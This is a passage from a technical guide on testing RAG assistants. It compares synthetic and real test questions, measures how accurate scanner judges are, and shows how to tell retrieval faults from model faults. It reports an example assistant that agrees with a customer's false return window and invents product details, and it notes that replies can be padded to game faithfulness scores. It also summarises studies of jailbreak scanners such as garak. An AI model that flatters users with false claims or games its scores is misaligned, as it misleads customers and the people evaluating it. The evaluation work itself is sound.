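Promptfoo's *RAG Source Attribution Plugin* sounds closest to the quality scan, since it tests whether a RAG system makes up citations. A typical question asks for the company's remote work policy, including the policy number and section. The criteria on the page fail replies that confidently cite specific documents or sections and pass replies that hedge with words like "typically". They don't include checking whether the cited document exists. Applied literally to the bank, they would fail "Section 1 of our disputes policy gives you 120 days", even if the citation was accurate, and pass "Banks typically allow about 60 days". The test suits an assistant with no documents to cite. For a working RAG system, someone should check each failure against the real documents.

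For ordinary quality testing, the examples in Promptfoo's *Evaluating RAG pipelines* use questions and expected answers that engineers write themselves. One test sends "How many weeks is maternity leave?" to the retriever alone and checks that the results include the right files. Another gives the model the correct document directly and checks its answer, so a retrieval fault cannot affect the result. Writing these tests takes more work than running a scan, but they separate retrieval failures from model failures, which the quality scan mixes together. Promptfoo can also generate more test cases, but its *Dataset generation* describes this as extending existing prompts and tests and does not mention the system's documents.

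### Do generated questions rank systems as real ones do?

A bank might use generated questions to choose between two retrievers or two language models. This works if the system that scores higher on generated questions also scores higher on customers' questions, even if its scores on the two sets differ.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on four sets of documents. Two were public, and two came from Pega, a software company where two of the researchers worked. For each set, they took about 100 human questions and had GPT-4o write 100 more from randomly chosen documents. They then ranked several RAG systems on both sets of questions and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

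τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so if only one pair is ordered differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In the first experiment, the systems used the same language model but retrieved different amounts of text: one chunk, up to five, up to ten, or the top ten however weakly they matched the question. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average τ of 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 for two other measures of similarity to that answer. In the second experiment, the systems used the same retrieval but different language models. The rankings differed substantially, and some values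 of τ were negative, so a team that relied on the generated questions could have chosen a worse model.

In the first result, the rankings may agree simply because more retrieved text generally gave better scores on both sets of questions. In the second, the human questions about the Pega documents came from real users, but the reference answers were a chatbot's replies that an expert had checked and edited. A model with a style similar to the chatbot's might have scored better for that reason. The researchers did not test for statistical significance because they had only four or five systems to rank.

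Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared retrieval methods using a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected another 322 questions by surveying 89 students. For 165 of the students' questions, they could identify a single page that should contain the answer. They measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the retriever's top five results include the right page.

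| Retrieval method | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors only, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Vectors only, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Vectors and keywords, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Adding keyword search improves the score on the generated questions but not on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as an inverted ranking, but the scores of 0.545 and 0.527 correspond to 90 and 87 of the 165 student questions, which is really a tie. Still, a team that trusted the generated questions would have chosen a system that takes eight times as long as the fastest one and finds no more of the pages students need.

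The number of questions doesn't explain the gap. When Kucia and Gawlik repeatedly drew 165 of the generated questions at random, Hit@5 for the combined method never fell below 0.824.

Together, the two studies suggest that generated questions can help a team decide roughly how much text to retrieve, but are a poor basis for choosing a language model or retrieval method. The evidence is limited because one study used language models that are now old and the other covers a single chatbot.

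### Why generated questions are different

The most obvious difference is wording. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. One generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", while students wrote things like "Timetable?" A model that writes a question while reading a document tends to reuse the document's terms, which helps keyword search find the document. For the bank, a generator might write, "Within how many days of the statement date must I report a disputed card transaction?" A customer might write, "charged twice, help". Some of the difference in Warsaw may come from the survey, since Kucia and Gawlik point out that people tired of a survey write less than they would to a chatbot.

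Generators can reduce this problem by rewriting their questions. In a 2026 guide, Red Hat describes a pipeline that extracts topics from a document, then writes questions and revises them to sound more like a user's. Red Hat also asks for a short outline of each document, partly to prevent questions that copy a sentence. The guide is the company's account of its own tool and includes no comparison with real questions.

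Generated questions also cover the wrong mix of topics. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. The students also asked about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered. This can badly distort an overall score. Suppose the bank's assistant always gets the opening hours wrong and everything else right. It would pass 80% of a scan with the same number of questions about each of the five documents, but if half of the bank's customers ask about opening hours, half get a wrong answer.

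The mix of topics can also make a retriever look better than it is. In Warsaw, a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 0.545 on the students' questions, the same as the best of the three retrievers. It would have scored only 0.233 on the generated questions, which were spread over many more pages. Real questions are therefore not necessarily a better test of retrieval, and a team that uses them should compare its retriever with this kind of simple baseline.

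No single page answered nearly half of the students' questions (157 of 322). Some needed personal details or live data, and others were too vague. Giskard's absent family covers part of this, because its questions are about specific things missing from the documents. But it is not designed to produce messages like "where's my money??", which the assistant should handle by asking what the customer means or passing them to a member of staff.

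When a generator writes a question from one passage, that passage is often enough to answer it. Van Elburg and colleagues found that on generated questions, the search usually ranked the most useful chunk first, even when the system retrieved only one. On most sets of human-written questions, the system that retrieved one chunk did clearly worse than systems that retrieved more. For example, a bank customer who has lost a card and sees a payment they didn't make needs the documents on both cards and disputes. Giskard's several-topic questions change the subject between messages, so they don't necessarily test whether the assistant can combine two documents in one answer. RAGProbe's combined questions do require several documents, but they join unrelated questions in a way that few customers would.

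Some tools filter out bad questions automatically. According to van Elburg and colleagues, *ARES* (2023), a framework for evaluating RAG systems, keeps a generated question only if searching with it retrieves the chunk it came from. This would probably remove questions like the one about the unnamed album. It would also remove reasonable questions with unusual wording, which a weak retriever is most likely to get wrong.

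#### Errors in the answer key

The scanner treats the documents as true, so if they give an outdated dispute window, it will fail an assistant that gives the current one. The Red Hat pipeline removes answers that the source document does not support, but it would keep the outdated answer because the document supports it. Someone at the bank who knows the current rules has to read at least some of the questions and answers. A surprising failure is a good place to start, since it may be caused by a mistake in the documents.

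The model that writes a question can also misread the document. For example, the window runs from the statement date, which a model could easily confuse with the transaction date. If the same model judges the reply, it may repeat the mistake and mark a correct answer wrong. In Giskard's demonstration, the scanner and the assistant are both set to use GPT-4o mini, so if the model confused the two dates each time, the scan would report a pass. Using a different model as the judge makes a shared mistake less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

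van Elburg and colleagues raise a related concern about style. GPT-4o wrote their generated questions and reference answers, which may have favoured GPT-4o when it was one of the systems under test. They suggest this as a possible reason for the disagreement between the rankings, but they did not test it separately.

#### Adding real questions

Before launch, a team may have no questions from real users. hamel.dev's *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?* recommends generated data for this stage and for rare failures, but warns that this data can't be used to measure how common a failure is in production. Microsoft recommends combining generated test sets with ones built from records of real use.

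A small number of real questions is enough to start with. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 from the intended users and comparing them with the generated ones by length, topic, the documents they need and whether the documents can answer them. The bank could take 100 messages from its support inbox and remove the customers' personal details. Sorting them by topic would show which documents should get more of the scan's questions. Running them through the assistant would show how well it handles messages like "charged twice, help".

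## How does a scanner judge an answer, and how often is it wrong?

A scanner's judge can miss bad replies or flag good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model judge on three sets of RAG answers that people had labelled. Its sensitivity ranged from 66% to 86% and its specificity from 71% to 79%.

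### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a string rule, which searches the reply for fixed words or patterns. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it ignores meaning. Brokman and colleagues describe a rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted a reply offering to produce unethical content as a refusal. Another rule looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon.

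A similarity score measures how close the reply is to an expected answer, and the judge fails any reply that scores below a cutoff. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then combines the fraction of the reply and the fraction of the expected answer that those words make up. Suppose the expected answer is "You have 120 days to dispute a payment". The wrong reply "You have 60 days to dispute a payment" matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.88. The correct reply "Within 120 days" matches only two and scores 0.36. BERTScore, which Giskard's older scan used, compares vectors instead of exact words, so it handles synonyms better but can still miss a wrong number.

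Entailment models are language models trained to decide whether one text supports another. The judge gives the model the document and the reply, and fails the reply if the estimated probability of support is too low. These models can be very small, such as HHEM-2.1-Open, from the RAG company Vectara, which has 110 million parameters. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a study by Vectara and the University of Waterloo, tested it on four sets of summaries with human labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, reached 73% to 77% depending on the prompt.

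Giskard's quality scan judges answers with a general language model that has a written rule in its prompt. In the documentation of its older scan, Giskard argues that checking whether a text meets a requirement is generally easier than writing one that does. This is plausible for the bank, since a model that can't state the correct dispute window can still detect that 60 and 120 differ. But language models also misapply rules or invent new ones. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the older Giskard scanner generated a requirement that the assistant should give users a way to report problems. The judge then failed an appropriate refusal to help someone hack a school's computers because it offered no way to report problems.

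### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A reply can be partly right, so some judges split it into claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of ways to detect hallucinations, gives the usual formula for a faithfulness score:

Faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the bank's assistant replies, "You have 120 days from the statement date to dispute the payment. A new debit card costs 12 euros. Your refund will arrive ten days later." The documents support the first two claims but contain nothing about refunds, so the score is 2/3.

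The formula gives every claim the same weight. If the reply had said 60 days and left out the refund, but correctly added that phone support opens at 8am on weekdays, it would also score 2/3. A customer who relied on that reply could lose the chance to recover a payment. An assistant can also raise its score by padding its reply with correct facts. Three more would take the original reply from 2/3 to 5/6, even though the invented refund would still be there.

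For a pass or a fail, a stricter rule makes more sense: one bad claim fails the whole reply. Chen and colleagues use this rule, and so do Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, which describes a judge for RAG answers. Their judge works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It does not see the documents at this stage, so they can't influence how it words the claims.
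2. The judge compares each claim with short, overlapping pieces of the retrieved text, which helps it notice small contradictions.
3. The judge checks each claim again against the whole text, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look.
4. The answer fails if any claim is contradicted or has no support.

The researchers illustrate the last check with an answer about a free trial, which states that verified new users can get one extra week. The rules about new users, verification and the extension are in different sentences, and no short piece of text contains all of them. A judge that read only the pieces would fail this claim, even though the full text supports it.

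Splitting an answer into claims doesn't always help, though. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did slightly better judging whole summaries than judging separate claims. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

### Contradicted or merely unsupported?

A judge also needs a rule for claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. A contradiction rule lets them pass, while a support rule fails them. Here is how the two rules treat some replies about the dispute window:

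| Reply | Contradiction rule | Support rule |
|---|---|---|
| "120 days from the statement date" | Pass | Pass |
| "60 days from the statement date" | Fail | Fail |
| "120 days, and your refund will arrive ten days later" | Pass | Fail |
| "120 days", after the bank has cut the window to 90 days but not updated the document | Pass | Pass |

Giskard's quality scan applies the contradiction rule to its direct questions, so an assistant could pass all of them even if every reply included an invented refund date.

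A support rule would catch the refund, but it can reject harmless replies. If the assistant says that transfers to France are free, a strict judge could reject the answer because the document mentions only the euro area and doesn't state that France is in it. Chen and colleagues' instructions to human annotators include a similar case. An answer correctly called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but its source article did not give his job title, so the annotators had to mark the claim as "not mentioned".

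Neither rule catches the outdated document in the last row. Chen and colleagues even told their annotators to accept a clearly wrong claim if the article supported it.

### How the rule changes the errors

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, University of Helsinki, 2026) compared all these kinds of judge except string rules on the same answers. Three small language models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions. One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

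Each question came with a short reference answer. The human labellers failed an answer if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim, but they accepted extra details that were true. The researchers then gave language models two rules for judging answers. The support rule treats anything in an answer that is missing from the reference as a hallucination. The correctness rule matches the human labellers' instructions.

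These figures combine the study's error counts over all 900 answers:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 51% | 87% |
| BERTScore | 69% | 71% |
| Entailment model | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4, support rule | 99% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness rule | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support rule | 89% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness rule | 86% | 89% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness rule | 35% | 95% |

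With the support rule, GPT-5.4 caught almost every wrong answer but also failed about three-quarters of the correct ones. Many of the correct answers failed because they included extra details. When the researchers removed such details from a sample of answers, the share of correct answers that failed the rule dropped from 53% to 23%.

The entailment model did badly for the same reason, since a single-name reference can't support a full sentence of explanation. The bank's documents contain much more than a short reference answer, so a support rule should raise fewer false alarms there. The bank may also want to catch unsupported additions, even if some are true. For both reasons, the 24% is not a forecast for RAG systems.

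Models apply the same rule differently. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged answers by the same support rule, but one passed 24% of the correct answers and the other passed 83%. If a team switches to a newer or cheaper judge, the reported failure rate could jump even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Llama-3-8B made the opposite mistake and accepted most of the wrong answers. Like all the other language models in the study, it had passed a check with six simple cases, so passing a few easy cases does not show that a judge can apply its rule to real answers.

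Accuracy figures for the same judge vary widely between studies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini missed 0.46% of wrong answers and flagged 8.5% of correct ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the researchers first discarded 147 of 2,000 cases in which the judge flagged an answer and then accepted it on a second look, which probably removed some false alarms. In the Helsinki study, GPT-5-mini missed 4% of wrong answers and flagged 51% of correct ones under the support rule. Under the correctness rule, it missed 16% of wrong answers and flagged 12% of correct ones.

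### Two judges, the same replies

Two accurate judges should give the same verdict on most replies. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) checked whether this holds for the security scanner garak. They ran 25 of the attack categories in version 0.13.2 against the language models Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category in each run, and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs.

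Two judges then marked these responses. One was garak's default judge for each category. About 82% of garak's built-in judges are string rules or similar heuristics, and the rest use models. The other was Grok-4.1, a general language model, with a written rule for deciding whether an attack had succeeded. Since both judges saw identical responses, any difference in the results came from the judges. The researchers measured it as a disagreement rate:

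D = responses with different verdicts / all responses

The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than 50% in six of them. Disagreement was lowest, at 1.3%, in the "Continuation" category. It reached 97% in the "Misleading" category, where the model has to refute a false claim. Two judges choosing at random would disagree only half the time, so careless mistakes can't explain this result, and the judges must have applied nearly opposite standards.

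#### Which judge was right?

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong, so the researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. It received the goal of each attack, the prompt and the response, but not the other verdicts. Across the 22 categories, garak's default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses and Grok-4.1 agreed on 89%. The paper calls this agreement accuracy. Here it is for some of the categories:

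| Category | garak's default judge | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Package hallucination | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Snowballed hallucination | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The default judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories, including leak replay. The score for package hallucination may also understate garak's accuracy. Garak's detector looks up each package name in a public repository, whereas GPT-5.2 had only the prompt and the response, so garak may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed.

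To check GPT-5.2's labels, the first author labelled 200 randomly chosen responses by hand. The two sets of labels matched on 93% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.85. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled an attack as successful and the first author did not.

If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all responses, each judge's true accuracy could differ from the measured figure by up to 7 percentage points. The range would be 65% to 79% for garak's default judges and 82% to 96% for Grok-4.1. These ranges don't overlap, so the overall improvement is probably real. The figures for single categories are less certain, because 200 responses across 25 categories average only about eight per category, and one person who worked on the study assigned all the human labels.

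The human check matters because language models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that one of their judges had an F1 score of 0.93 against labels from a language model, but only 0.69 against human labels. The judge and the labels probably came from the same model, which would make this an extreme case. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 come from different companies, so they may share fewer mistakes.

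#### What the ±33% means

A security scan usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Erez and colleagues give a range for this rate in each category by adding and subtracting the percentage of responses on which their judge, Grok-4.1, disagrees with GPT-5.2. The ranges are up to ±33 percentage points. For example, if Grok-4.1 counts 40% of attacks as successful and disagrees with GPT-5.2 on 33% of responses, the range runs from 7% to 73%.

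The 33-point figure is a worst case because it assumes that all the mistakes go in the same direction. If Grok-4.1 wrongly counted some attacks as successful and missed about as many others, the overall rate would be close to correct even though many verdicts were wrong. However, the error may also exceed 33 points. In the "Topic" category, Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 59.5% of responses, which would give about ±40 points by the same method.

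#### The cost of a better judge

Replacing all of garak's default judges with Grok-4.1 added $5.25 to a scan that cost a little under $15. Replacing only some of them gave most of the benefit for less money. Replacing the few judges where the switch helped most raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for $0.15, and replacing more of them raised it to 89% for $1.66. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88% accurate, no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

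The targets in this study were language models with no retriever or documents. Its results are good evidence that garak's default judges often need replacing, but they don't show how well Grok-4.1 would compare a reply with the bank's disputes document.

#### The earlier comparison of scanners

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues, from the same research group, had already found large judging errors. They ran garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models and labelled over a thousand of the responses by hand. In the worst case, garak's judges were wrong about 37% of successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which used language models as judges, were more reliable overall.

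This study also includes what may be the closest thing to an accuracy figure for Giskard. The error margin on the attack success rate ranged from 0.2% to 15.6%, depending on the target, in the group of tests that contains the older scan's check for implausible answers. But that group also includes tests for stereotypes and leaked information, and the older scan had no documents to check answers against.

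### Judges of RAG answers, compared with people

Tests on RAG answers are more relevant to the bank because they require the judge to compare a reply with a passage. Many of these tests use RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinated words. RAGTruth's question-answering part contains 5,767 answers from six models to 989 questions, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The annotators distinguished contradictions from unsupported information, and obvious cases from subtle ones.

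Chen and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, built a newer collection called TRIVIA+, with 3,224 answers and much longer passages. Two to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer failed if any sentence was unsupported or contradicted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the answers using a support rule. Its results on TRIVIA+, RAGTruth and a smaller set called Dolly are below. Chen and colleagues don't report specificity, but it can be calculated from the other figures they published.

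| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | 82% | 71% | 60% |
| RAGTruth, questions and answers | 86% | 79% | 48% |
| Dolly | 66% | 73% | 65% |

On RAGTruth, more than half of the flagged answers were correct according to the human labels. False alarms make up an even larger share of flags when the assistant makes few mistakes. If 10 of the bank's 200 replies were wrong, a judge with the same error rates as on RAGTruth would flag about 9 of them and about 40 correct replies, so someone would have to read about 49 replies to find the 9 wrong ones.

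The judge also did worse with long passages. Its F1 score on TRIVIA+ was 0.71 for passages under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. This supports Giskard's advice to keep documents short. The judge caught 83% of the answers with contradictions and 74% of those that were merely unsupported, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. In the Helsinki study, Claude Opus 4.7 had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 89% with the correctness rule, but the task was different.

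A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the kind of error in the test set. Some benchmarks contain hallucinations that researchers asked a model to write. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to detect hallucinations, and it got an F1 score of 0.996 on one of these benchmarks, but 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors occurred naturally. A tool maker's accuracy claim is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the test errors came from.

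#### Giving the judge examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve a judge by showing it human verdicts on similar texts. They used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries of each, chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed about them. Without examples, the best language-model judge had a balanced accuracy of 69%. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked.

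With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained clear hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones, for a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. These figures exclude 67 summaries that the annotators found hard to classify and called "questionable", of which the judge flagged 38 and passed 29.

The bank could not use this method on a first scan, because nobody has labelled any replies to the new questions. If the bank saves its questions and people label a few replies to each, the method could help when the engineers rerun the scan, because the judge would have examples to work from. The evidence so far is about summaries, though, and comes partly from a company that sells RAG software.

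#### How good are the human labels?

People also miss hallucinations. When Yu and colleagues rechecked the RAGTruth test answers, they found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had. In an earlier review of 408 answers, two annotators raised the number of passages marked as hallucinations from 86 to 865.

The 79% specificity on RAGTruth may be an underestimate, because correctly flagging an error that the annotators missed counts as a false alarm. Some of the judge's extra flags are still wrong, however. *LEMON* (2026) checked a sample of verdicts from another judge, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same kind of material. Most of the passages that judge flagged were real hallucinations, but its main fault was still flagging too much, and clear misses were rare.

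On the corrected set of 408 answers, Yu and colleagues' own judge caught 72% of the answers it should have flagged, and 85% of its flags were right. Its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative they tested.

Chen and colleagues also measured their annotators after two rounds of training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The Claude judge was right 75% of the time on the same collection. The two tests were not identical, but they suggest that one tired bank employee may not judge long passages much better than a language model.

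### Checking the judge in a document-based scan

None of these studies tested the judge in a scanner that writes questions from a company's own documents, and Giskard's *Generators* gives no accuracy figure for the quality scan, so the bank has no independent figure for the scan it would run. Results from RAGTruth or TRIVIA+ are only a rough guide, because the quality scan uses a different rule and the bank's documents are much shorter.

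Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking an automatic judge against a small set of human labels before relying on it. The bank could have someone who knows the policies label a sample of replies from its own scan without seeing the judge's verdicts. Replies to prompts that test whether the assistant refuses correctly need their own sample, since the judge's accuracy may differ on them.

The sample should include replies that passed. It's tempting to read only the failures, but the errors that the judge missed are all among the passes. Suppose a scan of 400 replies flags 60 and passes 340, and the bank's expert reads 50 from each group. She finds that 30 of the flagged replies are really wrong, and so are 3 of those that passed. Scaled up to the whole scan, this means the judge caught about 36 bad replies and missed about 20:

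| | Really wrong | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60) | 36 | 24 |
| Passed (340) | 20 | 320 |

The judge's sensitivity is about 64% (36/56), and its specificity is about 93% (320/344). The bank can use these figures to correct the scan's failure rate. But the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on how many bad replies the expert happened to draw among the 50 passes. With one instead of three, it would be 84%, and with seven it would be 43%. The bank should therefore spend most of any extra labelling time on replies that passed.

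## Can a scan tell whether the system ignored the documents or never found them?

A scan that records only questions and replies can't distinguish the two failures, since the bank's assistant could answer "60 days" in either case. To find the cause, the engineers need to check a record of what the system retrieved, or change one part of the system and ask the question again.

### Five causes of the same answer

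Here are five ways the assistant could end up saying "60 days", and where the engineers would find the evidence:

| Cause | What happened | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Nobody added the disputes policy to the knowledge base | The documents |
| Bad chunking | The software cut the policy in two, and "120 days" ended up apart from the words about disputes | The stored chunks |
| Failed retrieval | The chunk was intact, but the retriever returned the one on lost cards | The retrieved chunks |
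| Ignored context | The prompt contained "120 days", but the model wrote 60 | The full prompt |
| Bad instruction | The prompt told the model to agree with the customer, who had mentioned 60 days | The instructions in the prompt |

The most useful record is the full prompt, because it includes both the instructions and the passages that reached the model. The retriever's log may list the right chunk even if a reranker later dropped it. If "120 days" isn't in the prompt, the engineers can work backwards through the retrieved chunks, the stored chunks and the documents to find where it went missing.

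### Giskard's component labels

Giskard's quality scan groups failures by component by default, according to Giskard's *Scan API*. The three labels are "llm", when the model had the material it needed and still answered wrongly; "retrieval", when the assistant had to find information; and "history", when the answer depended on an earlier message.

Giskard assigns these labels by question family, without inspecting the system, so they don't diagnose the cause of a failure. It always counts failures on direct and false-premise questions under "llm", and failures on absent topics under both "llm" and "retrieval". If the bank's retriever broke down completely, every wrong answer to a direct question would still count as a model failure.

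The example in Giskard's tutorial *Scan a RAG Agent* shows that the quality scan doesn't distinguish between the two ways a RAG system fails, fetching the wrong documents and ignoring the right ones. The tutorial nevertheless states that the scan "is built to tell those apart".

### The coffee-shop scan

The example is a support assistant for a fictional shop called Aurora Coffee, with four short documents on returns, shipping, subscriptions and roasts. Giskard deliberately built two faults into it. The software cuts the documents every 60 characters, even in the middle of a word, and retrieves only the chunk that shares the most words with the question. The prompt tells the model, GPT-4o mini, to answer every question, to use general knowledge when the context doesn't help, and to agree with whatever the customer says.

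The scan ran ten scenarios, and the assistant failed two.

#### The 60-day return window

Aurora accepts returns only of unopened bags, within 30 days of delivery. In the failed scenario, a simulated customer claims in three messages that opened bags can be returned within 60 days. The assistant replies each time that Aurora accepts only unopened bags, but its second and third replies give the return window as 60 days. The judge correctly finds that this contradicts the document, and the report labels the failure "llm".

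The label implies that the model had the right deadline. The published code shows that it didn't. The first 60 characters of the returns document are "Returns: Aurora Coffee accepts returns of unopened bags with", and the next chunk starts with "in 30 days". The retriever splits each message at the spaces and counts the distinct words it shares with each chunk. Punctuation counts as part of a word, so "days." doesn't match "days". Applying this rule to the three messages gives these counts:

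| Customer's message | Chunk ending "bags with" | Chunk containing "30 days" | Best other chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When chunks tie, the code takes whichever comes first in the list, which here is the chunk without the deadline. The code therefore retrieves that chunk all three times, and "30 days" never reaches the model. If the two returns chunks had been in the opposite order, the code would have retrieved the deadline for the first and third messages.

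The model made good use of the passage it had. It corrected the customer about opened bags, despite the prompt's instruction to agree. It also repeated the customer's 60-day return window, the only one in its input. A more careful model might have declined to confirm the number, so the label has some basis. But the engineers should start with the chunking, the retriever and the instruction to agree.

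#### The seasonal blend

In the other failed scenario, the customer asks about a seasonal blend that none of the documents mention. The assistant confirms that the blend can be part of a subscription and makes up flavours, such as caramel in the fall and citrus in the spring. The report labels this failure both "llm" and "retrieval", and Giskard attributes it to the short chunks and the word matching.

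The retriever did perform badly. By the same count, it returned a chunk about subscriptions for the first two messages and one about shipping for the question about flavours. But even a perfect retriever couldn't have found a description of the coffee, because the documents don't contain one. At best, it could have returned the document on roasts, which describes two other coffees. The prompt included an instruction to answer from general knowledge in this situation, and the model did, so the instruction is the most likely main cause.

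#### The report and the fix

The report gives pass rates of 6 out of 8 for "llm", 1 out of 2 for "retrieval" and 2 out of 2 for "history". The totals add up to twelve, not ten, because some of the ten scenarios have two labels. All ten used the same broken retriever, so the figures can't measure each part of the system separately. The only "retrieval" failure was the seasonal blend, where there was nothing to retrieve.

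A language model also writes a recommendation from the pass rates. For the coffee shop, it suggests improving retrieval, making the model better at resisting false claims, and detecting questions that the documents don't cover. Improving retrieval is good advice, but the scan reached it by accident, since the failure it would have prevented was listed under "llm". The recommendation doesn't mention the instruction to agree with customers. Giskard warns that these recommendations can be "confidently wrong about the cause". The engineers can instead group the results by type of failure, such as agreeing with a false premise, which describes what happened without suggesting a cause.

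The tutorial then replaces the retriever with one that returns two whole documents, and replaces the prompt with one that limits the model to the context and tells it to admit when it doesn't know. All ten scenarios now pass. But because Giskard changed both parts together, the result doesn't show which change fixed which failure:

| | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 8 of 10 passed | Not reported |
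| New retriever | Not reported | 10 of 10 passed |

The missing combinations would probably be informative. With only the new prompt, the model should decline to confirm the 60 days. The judge would probably pass that reply because it contradicts nothing, but the customer still wouldn't learn about the 30-day limit. With only the new retriever, the assistant would probably give the right return window but might keep inventing details about the seasonal blend.

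### Tests that separate the causes

If the bank's engineers can edit the prompt, they can find the cause of most failures by changing one thing and asking the same question again. Suppose the assistant has just said "60 days":

| Change to the prompt | New reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the disputes document | 120 days | The document was missing, badly chunked or not retrieved |
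| Add the disputes document | 60 days | The model ignores the document, or an instruction overrides it |
| Add the document without "120 days" | Says it doesn't know | The assistant needs the passage to answer |
| Add the document without "120 days" | 60 or 120 days | The model answers from memory or copies the customer |
| Add the document with "90 days" instead | 90 days | The model follows the passage |
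| Add the document with "90 days" instead | 60 or 120 days | The model does not follow the passage |

To test for a bad instruction, the engineers should change only the instruction and keep the passages the same. They should repeat each test a few times, since the model's replies can vary.

A model may find the answer in a single clean document but miss it among several chunks. If the assistant succeeds with the disputes document alone, the engineers should also test it with that document added to the chunks the retriever returned.

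To test whether the model needs the passage, it's better to remove only the key fact than the whole context. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two contexts, one that contains the answer and one that lacks it. The model should answer with the first and decline with the second. If it answers correctly without the key fact, it may be relying on what it learned in training. Removing the whole context is a less precise test because even irrelevant text can change the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models given context, relevant or not, disregarded what they had learned more than 60% of the time.

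Changing the fact is particularly useful when the assistant already answers correctly. If it says "120 days", it may have read the document or guessed well, and only a changed document can distinguish the two. The engineers should change the number everywhere it appears in the passage, because otherwise they are testing how the assistant handles a contradiction. They can edit the passage in the prompt, which tests only the model, or in a test copy of the knowledge base, which also tests the retriever. If the second test fails, they still need to check whether the edited passage reached the prompt.

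### Measuring retrieval and use

These tests explain individual failures. To compare the retriever with the model over a whole scan, the engineers can calculate two scores for each question:

Context recall = claims in the correct answer that the context supports / all claims in the correct answer

Context use = supported claims that also appear in the reply / claims in the correct answer that the context supports

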